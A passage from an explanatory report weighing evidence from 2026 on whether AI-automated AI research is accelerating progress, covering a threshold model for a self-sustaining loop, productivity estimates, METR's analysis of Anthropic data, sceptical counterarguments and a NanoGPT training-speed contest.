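Cannell says in a footnote that he has found potential for perhaps a few orders of magnitude of improvement, but he expects developers to need much of it just to reach powerful AI. One commenter on the post expected software to yield one to three orders of magnitude over months, not days, before hardware became the bottleneck. The commenter's estimate is far below Forethought's range, but still far more than low-level tuning could provide.

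### Measurements from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. The condition is:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They set the last term at 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI tests into one score. The middle term must then be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that an AI that scores one point higher on the index has to make its developer's research about 15% more productive.

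The real figure was probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If all of that came from the 16 points, each point was worth about 9%, because 1.09^16 is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, but that the gain per point has been rising.

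The result depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improved 10 times a year, as Ho's 2026 estimate suggests, and research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. At Gundlach's estimate of 2.5 times a year, the threshold would rise to about 18%. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

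Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. He argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, and that diminishing returns will make each further acceleration require much more computing power and money.

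A study of a public programming contest shows how much work such gains can take. Contestants try to train NanoGPT, a small language model, to a fixed standard as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the full 33-fold speed-up would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years for one full-time programmer. AI agents had made only small contributions.

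*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot quickly takes the low-hanging ones, but that doesn't show whether it can reach the rest. For the same reason, a burst of improvements from a new model is weak evidence that the model can keep up the pace.

Recent evidence from inside AI companies increasingly suggests that progress is accelerating. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, reports that the company later acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR, which also examined Anthropic's internal data, as saying that faster growth in training compute did not cause an acceleration that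 began in late 2025. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

If METR is right, Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration is out of date, at least for Anthropic. Some forecasters now expect automated AI research sooner. *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi's response to the report, puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. But METR relied on an index that Anthropic built for its own use and on data that outsiders can't check. A doubled pace could also be a one-time benefit of better coding tools. We could conclude that the loop sustains itself only if the pace kept rising without more chips or researchers.

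These measurements also provide little information about low-level code. Capability indexes are based on a model's answers, so faster code raises the score only when the developer uses the saved computing time for something else, such as a larger training run or more experiments.
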